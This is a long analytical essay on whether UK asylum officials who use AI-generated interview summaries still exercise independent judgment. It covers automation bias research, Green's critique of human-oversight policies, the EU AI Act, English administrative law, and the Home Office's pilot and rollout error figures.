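If the official changes his decision after reading the summary, he may be correcting a mistake or simply deferring to the machine. If he missed page 41 and wrote "refuse", a summary that leads him back to that page helps as it should. Another official may change "grant" to "refuse" because he reads in the summary that the dates are inconsistent. He has also moved toward the machine's version, but he has no better reason for his decision than before.

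Counting how often officials change their judgments after seeing a machine summary isn't enough to tell whether they considered it carefully. Of the radiologists' 70 revisions, 65 brought them into line with the software. Some of these may reflect deference, but many may have been corrections, because the software was usually right. A lack of changes is just as ambiguous, because an official may have weighed the summary and rejected it, or never read it properly.

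The explanation is more informative if it identifies something in the transcript that the official overlooked in his first judgment. "Page 41 explains the dates" meets that test if he had not cited page 41 before, but "The claimant said March on page 12 and May on page 30" does not if he had already considered both pages. An auditor can check this without guessing what the official was thinking. The summary may still have determined which pages he reread.

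The log could also make officials more cautious about changing their minds. If an official first writes "grant" and then refuses, a claimant who can obtain the log has a good argument for an appeal. This protects claimants against unexplained deference to the machine, but it also gives officials a reason to word their first judgment so vaguely that it fits either outcome, or to keep one they no longer believe.

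## The view that rules on individual deciders cannot secure human judgment

Some sceptics doubt that any rule addressed to an individual official can secure his judgment, and would rather regulate his department. An official who follows every rule described so far, with full authority, no chatbots and a locked first judgment, may still have 15 claims to close by Friday. His department sets his caseload, buys his software and decides what counts as good work.

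*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Green concluded that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in the ways these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms. He wanted governments to justify an algorithm, and the human role alongside it, before anyone used it. He did not want them to respond by automating everything.

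### What the 41 policies expect of people

Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned tools that American courts and child-welfare agencies use to predict risk. Green sorted them all by their central requirement.

| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the rule |
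| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial-recognition law | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients do little good or are very hard to achieve |

His evidence on discretion shows that people sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, typically to detain defendants whom the tools would have released. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An override rate, whether high or low, therefore does not show that people are judging well.

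Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers are generally expected to have the power to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have that power. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The ICO's 2026 draft has since defined "meaningful", but defining the term doesn't make people better at the task.

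A tool can also change what people look for without their noticing. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A summary with a heading for inconsistencies might similarly lead an asylum official to focus more on the claimant's dates and less on the danger she faces.

Green takes a more general explanation from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organization installs a machine because it does a job better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine, which is harder than the original job. The asylum summarizer only partly fits this description. The Home Office adopted it to save time, and an official who reads all 60 pages can notice that page 41 is missing from the summary, but he may not have time to read them all.

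Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and face matches, which give a reviewer little to check. Officials can compare each sentence of a summary with the transcript, so this evidence does not show that they would fail to catch errors in a summary. The evidence is also mixed, since Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors.

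### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second argument is that a human reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

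In effect, the court allowed the score because the sentence was independent of it. Green finds this contradictory. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and if it may not change any, judges have no reason to look at it. This dilemma only partly applies to summaries, because a summary can save time without changing any outcome. But a department that says its summarizer improves decisions can't also say that it never affects them.

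The human reviewer is also convenient to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to introduce the system. A minister could similarly respond to a wrongful asylum refusal by saying that officials must read all the evidence, without mentioning how much time they had to read it.

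The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has since collected examples of such organizational pressure. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists common assumptions about oversight that often prove false, including that reviewers have real authority, that they know when to intervene and that adding a person stops a decision from being automated.

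Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and often sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

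The EDPS also describes an experiment by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

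These cases support Green's view that the organization matters more than the wording of the rule, but they leave more room for improvement than he does. If managers prevented the Polish advisers from overriding the algorithm, different managers might have helped them override it well. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and training, and protecting those who disagree with the system. It adds that these measures cannot make up for a defective system, and that public evaluation and approval should come before deployment.

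### The AI Act's duty on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to address the psychological problem. Providers of high-risk systems must design them for effective human oversight and enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They also explain why it will be hard to enforce.

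The duty falls on the system's provider, but many causes of automation bias, such as workload, fatigue and poor training, arise in the organization that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organization to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that both parties share the duty. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one to notify users. On that reading, a line above each summary saying that AI can make mistakes would be enough, although the article that imposes the duty requires oversight to be effective.

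Anyone enforcing a stricter reading has to prove that overseers remained unaware of the bias or gave in to it, and a single decision rarely shows this. An official who refuses a claim after reading "inconsistent dates" may have relied too much on the summary, or he may have read the transcript and not believed the claimant. Psychologists usually need many decisions under experimental conditions to tell the difference, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting an office's work for this purpose would cost too much in most legal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable option for now. A psychologist could, for example, examine what the office told its officials about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest that they were paying attention.

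The expert would also find it difficult to show that a decision was biased, because that requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and in legal proceedings only another legal procedure can establish that. This is less of an obstacle to testing independence, which requires a comparable decision made without the summary but doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The duty may not apply to many summarizers. It covers only high-risk systems, and a provider may assess its own tool as outside that class if the tool performs a preparatory task. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can over-rely on a tool meant only to support them. They suggest that a provider should have to check its safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

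### Making the institution justify the system first

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the harm its errors could do.

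If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would automate it mostly or entirely. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green thinks people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to test people and the algorithm together before adopting it. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, then laboratory studies with the professionals who would use the system, and continued monitoring once it is in use. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments submit a report, the council discusses it at a public meeting, and no department may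 use the technology without the council's approval.

Asylum decisions need much discretion, so on this approach officials should work without the summarizer unless the Home Office can show that it improves their decisions. The 2024 pilots did not show this, since decisions passed the quality review about as often without the tool as with it. The pilots also could not show whether officials would catch the worst summaries, because specialists had already withdrawn them.

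This approach also has weaknesses. The agency that wants the software also writes the report, and an elected council may approve a bad tool because it is cheap. Professionals may read more carefully in a laboratory than they would with a backlog. Continued monitoring could reveal the difference, but only if the agency measures more than how often officials override the algorithm.

### People, AI and the two together

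Many people expect a human and an AI system to do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to compare results from different tasks.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
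| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.53 standard deviations means the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But people with AI still did worse than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

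In the older analysis, by the same researchers, the loss came from tasks where the AI was better than people. The combination lost 0.54 on those tasks and gained 0.46 on tasks where people were better, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, the newest in that analysis, showed no clear gain or loss. The 2026 results suggest that the problem was not fading, although the 2022 and 2023 studies could have been read that way.

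The implications of these results for a rule depend on what would happen without it. If officials would otherwise decide unaided, AI help looks like an improvement. If a department would otherwise automate the decision, adding a human reviewer may well make it less accurate where the AI is better at the task. The results therefore support Green's doubts about people as a check on algorithms more than they support any general claim that AI makes people decide worse.

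The averages may not apply directly to asylum claims, mainly because the experiments needed a way to score performance, and nobody has an answer key for whether a claimant is telling the truth. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and some measured speed or creative quality instead of accuracy. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

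These combinations may disappoint partly because people and AI make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions under which combining their predictions is more accurate than either alone, and finds that these depend heavily on how their errors are correlated. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions on real forecasting questions, and prompting them to err differently from people had little effect. An official who reads only the machine summary is an extreme case, because he misses everything it leaves out.

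Better design of AI tools may help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time. When an adviser's confidence tracked its errors more closely, people who used it were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgments. A summarizer that marked doubtful passages might help in a similar way, though it would also need to list the pages it had left out.

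Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is mildly encouraging for courts that divide the work this way. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, contrary to the studies Green cites. These comparisons are exploratory and do not show what caused the differences. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, gained less from AI than other participants. Green plans to begin testing with laypeople on crowdwork platforms, so the results may not carry over to trained officials.

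### Reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of the requirement for a human decision can accept all these figures and reply that accuracy was never the only reason for it. The South African and Quebec judges objected to machine-made rulings even where the outcome might have been correct, because the parties had a right to a decision from a particular person or court.

One such reason is that the claimant should get a hearing. She can tell an official why she mentioned two different months, and he can consider whether a frightened person might talk that way. Green himself cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also cites doubts about a general right to a human decision, so the case for human judgment is probably stronger in asylum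 claims than in parking permit applications.

The claimant may also want someone to answer for the decision, by giving reasons, defending them on appeal and facing consequences if he was careless. A program cannot do this. The people who bought it can, but they usually know nothing about her case.

The AI Act may reflect similar priorities. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, to distrust accurate algorithms. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have been willing to tolerate some human errors to keep people making the decisions. This choice is defensible, but much of the harm from those errors falls on claimants, including those whose valid claims a person wrongly refuses.

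This reply refutes the argument that a more accurate machine should replace the official, but Green does not make that argument, and most of what he says is unaffected. If the claimant is owed a hearing, it matters even more whether the official has the time and inclination to read what she said. A good summary might lead him to the right outcome without his reading her words. That would satisfy someone who cares only about accuracy, but it would not give her a hearing.

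Responsibility also cannot rest on the individual decider alone. An official can explain why he rejected evidence, but not why he was never shown it. If his department gave him ten minutes per claim and a summary that omitted page 41, the people who made those choices should answer for them too. Green argues that even effective human oversight would shift blame away from them.

An appeal gives the claimant another chance to explain, and the EDPS recommends that organizations also use appeals and complaints to find patterns of error. If several claimants reported that their later explanations were missing, the department could discover a fault that no single official would notice. But as Green observes, people already harmed by a decision have to seek the remedy themselves, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so.

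His own alternative has a different limit. Even if the Home Office proved that officials usually catch omissions, and Parliament approved the summarizer on that basis, the claimant would know only how officials perform on average. She would still need a rule for her own case and a way to find out whether her official had read page 41.

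## Whether deciding from a machine summary counts as considering the case

English public law already requires an official deciding an asylum claim to take everything material into account. In *Karanakaran* (2000), an appeal about how to assess such claims, Lord Justice Sedley said that everything capable of having a bearing must get "the weight, great or little, due to it". The official may read the claimant's explanation on page 41 and disbelieve it, but he may not decide as if she had never given it.

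The rule is much older than language models. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, applied it to the Home Office's AI tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion dated February 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that wants the tools suspended, commissioned the opinion and published it in March. It is therefore an argument from one side, though the barristers concede more to the Home Office than the group's campaign does.

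### What the official must consider

Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, an official assesses an asylum claim in two stages. He first decides whether the claimant more likely than not has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as her religion or political opinion, and whether she really fears it. He then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would face persecution if she went back. The second standard is easier to meet, but a false inconsistency about her arrest could lead him to disbelieve her at the first stage and reject her claim before he considers the danger she faces.

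The courts also look for evidence of this work in the written decision. The barristers cite *YH (Iraq)*, a 2010 ruling, for the principle that officials must show "by their reasoning" that they have properly considered every factor that might favour the applicant.

The barristers think an official who has not properly considered a fact himself cannot rely on an AI tool having taken it into account. They see no problem if he uses the summary as an aid and still considers the whole transcript. If he relies on the summary at the expense of the transcript, and the summary leaves out something relevant, they see a significant risk of "process irrationality", a legal fault in how he reached the decision. The table applies this reasoning to page 41.

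| | Summary mentions both arrests | Summary omits both arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Official considers the whole transcript | Lawful on this point | Lawful on this point |
| Official reads only the summary | Uncertain | Probably unlawful, because he has not considered relevant evidence |

It is uncertain whether an official who reads only a complete summary has considered the case. He can weigh the fact that the claimant described two arrests. But *Karanakaran* also requires him to evaluate how believable her account is, and a summary rarely shows whether she volunteered an explanation or gave it only after the interviewer challenged her. Relying on the summary alone would be hard to defend where the claim depends on whether she is telling the truth, but easier where nobody disputes the facts and the claim depends on conditions in her country.

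An official who skips the transcript is also taking a chance with her claim, even when the summary turns out to be complete.

### Conditions for relying on a summary

People have long made decisions using notes that someone else prepared. On the barristers' reasoning, an official could safely rely on such a note if it left out nothing material, he had the record to check it against, and he gave the case real thought. The same conditions apply to a machine summary, but some are harder to meet.

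The first condition is harder because a language model, unlike a clerk, can't reliably explain why it left out page 41. The official could ask it, but its reply would be new text and might not describe how the model produced the summary.

The barristers also list ways in which language models lose information. Research they cite found that models handle the middle of a long text less well than the beginning and end. Other studies found that models handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly, and that they are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. Most of these weaknesses could affect how a model summarises a remark on page 41 of 60 from a frightened person speaking through an interpreter.

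Most of these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may do better. However, according to Open Rights Group's October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both asylum tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The second condition, access to the record, is easy to meet formally because the transcript is in the file, but using the transcript is harder. The pilot version of the summarizer gave no page references, which the Home Office describes as a deliberate choice to keep the tool technically simple. An official who doubts the line about inconsistent dates has to search the transcript for every mention of an arrest.

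The barristers propose a tool that only indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. An index can also leave things out, but each entry points the official to the claimant's own words, and the official cannot decide a claim from paragraph numbers alone.

The third condition is the easiest to meet when an official works from a machine summary. He can still give the case real thought, although he may have less reason to.

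The barristers briefly mention that the parties to a lawsuit can correct the judge at a hearing, which is another safeguard. Partly for this reason, the barristers accept that a summary could be invaluable to a judge managing a lawsuit with a mass of correspondence. The asylum claimant has no chance to correct the official, because she does not see the summary before the decision.

### Whether the official has handed over the decision

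A separate rule forbids officials to hand their decisions to someone else, with a large exception for government departments. Under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, civil servants can generally take decisions in a minister's name, so the Home Secretary does not have to read the transcript herself. The official who acts for her can explain his decision and be disciplined if he makes it carelessly.

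On the barristers' current understanding, Home Office officials use the tools as an aid and still exercise independent judgment, so the barristers don't argue that the department has handed asylum decisions to a program. They say their view may change depending on how officials use the tools in practice, and they expect courts to have to decide how much reliance on AI the rule allows.

This concession narrows the dispute considerably. The Quebec judge annulled an arbitrator's award because the parties had not received a decision from the person they chose. The British argument does not require proof of anything similar. An official can satisfy the rule on delegation by making the decision himself and still act unlawfully because he never considered page 41.

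It also means that the minister's usual defence, that the tool cannot decide a claim, answers an accusation that the barristers have not made.

### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tested the summarizer in 2024 together with Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool that finds and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the search tool's purpose is "to provide the policy basis for decisions". Since the second stage of an asylum decision depends on those conditions, an omission from the search tool's summary could matter as much as one from the interview summary.

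| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
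| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. The Home Office acknowledges that these units may not represent the others, and that all its methods, including the case logs, relied on self-reports by officials.

When specialists withdrew a summary, the claim continued in the usual way, so the average saving seems to leave out cases in which the tool failed. If officials saved nothing on those 9% of cases, the average across all cases would be about 21 minutes instead of 23. The published figures also don't include the time specialists spent checking every summary.

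We can learn very little from the evaluation about whether the summaries changed who got asylum. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it did not publish the share of claims that officials granted or refused in either group. It also said the numbers were too small to test fully for differences between other groups of claimants.

The groups were small even for a simple comparison. If officials grant about half of all claims, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the grant rates of a group of 334 claims and a group of 95. The margin for a single nationality would be wider. The tool could have turned one grant in 20 into a refusal without the pilot detecting it. The pilot would also have missed a tool that turned some grants into refusals and as many refusals into grants.

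The quality review has a different limitation. Similar proportions of decisions passed with and without the tool, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the tool, but the barristers are right that the review does not measure whether the summaries included the facts that mattered. They would make that the test of quality, because officials have a legal duty to consider those facts. The review is still better evidence than the barristers allow, because a footnote to the evaluation describes it as a record of quality assessments, while they appear to read it as a comparison of outcomes.

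Officials' views were mixed. Of the 26 people surveyed, 77% (about 20) felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% (about 17) wanted to keep using it, but only 42% (about 11) thought it gave them the right amount of information. A further figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, has since appeared in campaign briefings and the press. If it comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

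A second survey, after the later phase, got only six replies, which the Home Office left out. The results are too limited to support either side, although it is striking that some users lacked confidence in summaries that specialists had already approved.

The policy-search pilot found larger savings of about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. But only 54% wanted to keep it, and some saw no advantage over searching the policy notes directly. The barristers make the same point and ask why the department, which writes the notes, doesn't make them easier to read.

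### Where the 23 minutes came from

The main disagreement about the summarizer is over the time it saves. If officials must carefully consider the whole transcript to confirm each summary, the barristers find it "difficult to conceive how any efficiencies would be realised". They suspect that officials are not required to consider the full transcript and that they rely on the summaries to a material extent.

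Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, makes the point more strongly. He points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. He also describes the summary as what the decision-maker actually reads.

The figures do not support that last description very well. If 23 minutes was a saving of 32%, officials with the tool still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, far longer than it takes to read a short summary. For a 50-page transcript, that is about a page a minute. These are averages of self-reported times, so a few officials could have hardly opened the transcript, but most were evidently reading something long.

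The time saved could also have an innocent explanation. The Home Office says that the tool speeds up "(re)familiarisation", and users described the summary as a refresher. An official may read a transcript, put the file away for two weeks and then need a reminder before writing the decision. If the summary only replaces the second reading, he has still considered everything. People may also read faster when they know roughly what is coming, although the expectation can affect what they notice.

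But this explanation doesn't fit every official. As the barristers note, the person who decides a claim may not have conducted the interview. An official who didn't conduct it has no memory of it to refresh, so any time he saves must come from his first reading.

The pilot did not separate first readings of a transcript from later ones, though doing so would do much to settle the argument. It would support the Home Office if officials saved time mainly on second readings, but the barristers' suspicion would look much stronger if officials spent 23 minutes less on a transcript they had never seen.

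Even if the tool does save time, it may not save public money. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If the tool led to one extra appeal for every 100 claims, the added cost would average £40 a claim, which the department would have to weigh against saving 23 minutes of an official's time. According to the evaluation, a larger sample is needed to judge value for money.

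### The minister's answer

The barristers wrote that they could see no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material fully. Norris told Parliament of the requirement to read all the evidence on 28 April 2026, two months after their opinion. But an earlier Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, which the opinion quotes, had already mentioned a requirement to review the full transcript.

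The rule therefore exists, and it is right because an official who obeys it has the explanation on page 41 in front of him, whatever the summary omits. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister who chairs a cross-party group on refugees, had asked for much the same. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes him as saying that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents".

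Norris was less helpful on the question he had been asked, which was how the department stops inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. He replied that the quality-assurance framework covers whether officials have considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, and that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the summarizer. He did not mention any check of the summaries before use, such as the one used in the pilots.

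The framework's question is sensible, but a reviewer can answer it only from the file. The barristers want more than an instruction, so they propose technical measures that make officials view the original material, and an audit trail that records each step.

The Home Office has openly disagreed with them on another point. They argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used in their claims and how, and to see the summary. The department replied to a freedom of information request that it would not tell claimants, because the tool is an additional aid and officials still review the full transcript. According to Illingworth, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that claimants are not specifically told.

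The department's position is coherent if officials actually read everything. The summary then adds no evidence, and the claimant can already get the transcript and the audio recording. Applicants do not normally correct an official's private notes before the official decides. Sending out every summary for comment would also take time, particularly when the claimant needs a translation.

But the whole argument depends on the reading, and the claimant cannot confirm it. Giving her a short period to comment on the summary would take some resources, though probably fewer than an appeal over an omission she could have pointed out.

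Data-protection law may give her another way to see the summary. Because it contains her personal data, she would normally have a right to get a copy and have any inaccuracies corrected. The law allows exceptions where these rights would prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot foresee how that could apply here. But she has to know the summary exists before she can ask for it.

### The duty to investigate the tool

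Public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before they act, which English lawyers call the Tameside duty. The barristers also think the Home Office has a heightened duty to find out how well its tools work, because mistakes in asylum cases can send people back to persecution. They say it should measure how often the tools produce inaccurate text, whether they make decisions worse, whether they disadvantage some groups and whether something simpler would save as much time. It should then keep monitoring all this after the rollout.

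A claimant who used this argument would have to show that the department had not done enough to justify giving her official the tool. She would not have to prove what he read. Green similarly proposes that an agency should justify an algorithm before adopting it, but here a court would consider the justification afterwards.

Government guidance could strengthen the argument. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control, test their tools and be open about them. The barristers doubt that claimants can enforce it directly, but think it helps to show what is reasonable and fair. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles for these tools, citing the timing of the pilots, though the Playbook came out before the full rollout of either tool.

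The barristers suggest a similar argument under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Article 3 requires an independent and rigorous assessment before a country sends someone to a place where they may face such treatment. The barristers object to using AI without safeguards, but they do not think it is necessarily incompatible with this requirement. They think a robust appeals process is one safeguard that could help.

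Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a record backlog of 104,400 appeals, and immigration judges are now allowed to use summaries of the evidence from Microsoft's Copilot.

### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy-search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarizer to all caseworkers from April 2026. The department's replies to MPs and freedom of information requests have since revealed how it checks the summaries. Between April and July, specialists examined 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the Electronic Immigration Network, a news and information service.

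Open Rights Group compares these results with the pilot's 9% and reports that errors have increased. This is plausible but not certain. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate for the second review would probably be between 10% and 20%, and the low end of that range is only just above the pilot's figure. It is also unclear how the specialists picked the summaries and whether they applied the same standard as in 2024.

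The group also objects that the department checked only about 0.3% of its summaries. This estimate assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases handled in the four months, and the Home Office has not published the real number.

A random sample of 203 measures the error rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the percentage checked hardly affects the measurement. But it matters a great deal to claimants, because checking three in every 1,000 summaries leaves nearly all the bad ones in use. In the pilot, specialists removed bad summaries before anyone could rely on them. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit, officials would have received about 10,000 unfit summaries.

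The marking scheme is more troubling than the failure rate. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. Relevance, one of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail.

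Suppose a specialist marks a summary of our claimant's interview that gives both dates correctly and describes her claim clearly, but omits the second arrest. The specialist might give it a low score for relevance and still pass it, because it is consistent with the transcript and helps an official understand the outline of the case. Yet an official who relied on such a summary could decide unlawfully. The department's test suits a tool that only orients people who will read everything anyway, not one that some officials may use as a substitute for reading.

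Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If about 15% of summaries are unfit, most officials who received one either did not notice or did not report it. Neither is reassuring, although an official who spots a mistake, ignores the summary and reads the transcript has done his job even if he doesn't report it.

According to Illingworth, the department's only mandatory quality check covers whether officials considered the evidence and does not cover the summaries themselves. The policy-search tool gets even less checking. Turley confirmed in August that testing of it had ended, EIN reports.

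Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. According to its analysis, officials have made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims may all have changed, so these figures don't show that the summarizer slowed anyone down. But a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with the other things that determine how long claimants wait.

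Pressure to decide quickly was a problem before the summarizer's full rollout. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, sent the Home Secretary ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) on 5 March. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* highlights the inspectorate's finding that decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" while the Home Office cleared its backlog. Officials under that kind of pressure have the most reason to rely on a summary instead of reading the transcript.

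The inspectorate may examine the tools themselves. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it draws up next year's topics, but would not confirm what it is considering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It said it had already found one tool's effectiveness and reliability to be "varied".

A Home Office spokesperson said the tools only help officials navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations. Open Rights Group wants an independent audit and the suspension of both tools, but the department has no plans for such an audit. An updated evaluation would be more useful than the first if it reported grant rates with and without the summarizer and counted the material facts each summary left out.

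### How a claimant could challenge a refusal

No court appears to have ruled on either tool. Open Rights Group believes the legal opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" (quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*), but a claimant who does not know about the summary is unlikely to bring one.

She may not need to mention the summary. Suppose her refusal letter says she gave two different dates for her arrest but doesn't mention a second arrest. She can point to page 41 of the transcript and to the principle that an official's reasons must deal with the factors in her favour. The argument is the same whether a machine, a colleague or the official's own haste caused the omission.

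The same argument would probably fail if the letter said, "You claim that the police arrested you twice, but I do not accept this," because the official would then appear to have considered her explanation. But he could have written the same sentence after weighing her explanation carefully against the rest of the interview, or after reading it in a better summary and rejecting it in a few seconds.

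## Whether a summary changes the judgment of a reader who is free to disagree

Suppose the asylum official obeys the rule. He reads the one-page summary and then all 60 pages of the transcript, and he knows he may ignore anything in the summary. The summary could still affect his decision in two ways.

A summary can mislead the reader through its content, by leaving out the claimant's explanation on page 41 or by stating something more firmly than she did. It can also affect how he interprets what he reads next. If the summary lists March and May under "inconsistencies", he may reach page 41 already thinking of the claimant as someone who changes her story, and take her explanation for an excuse.

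Reading the transcript is a good remedy for an omission in a summary, because the reader sees the missing passage. It is a weaker remedy for framing, which affects how the reader interprets the transcript. A summary could include every important fact, contain no errors and still make the reader more suspicious than the transcript alone would have. Researchers can therefore measure misleading content by comparing summaries with their sources, but to measure the effect of framing they have to run experiments on readers.

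### What summaries leave out

Many of the recent measurements come from medicine, where doctors use AI to summarize patients' charts. In September 2025 a breast surgery team tried an AI assistant on 62 charts. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that 84% of the summaries scored highly for accuracy, but 45% scored badly for leaving out pertinent information. A summary can omit something important even if every sentence in it is correct, so a doctor who spot-checks the sentences will find few mistakes and may come to trust the summary too much.

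*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches patients' records for facts missing from a summary. Two doctors independently reviewed the ten most likely omissions it found for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25, both doctors confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission, and the average was 2.8 per summary. The real number may be higher, because the doctors reviewed only ten possible omissions per summary.

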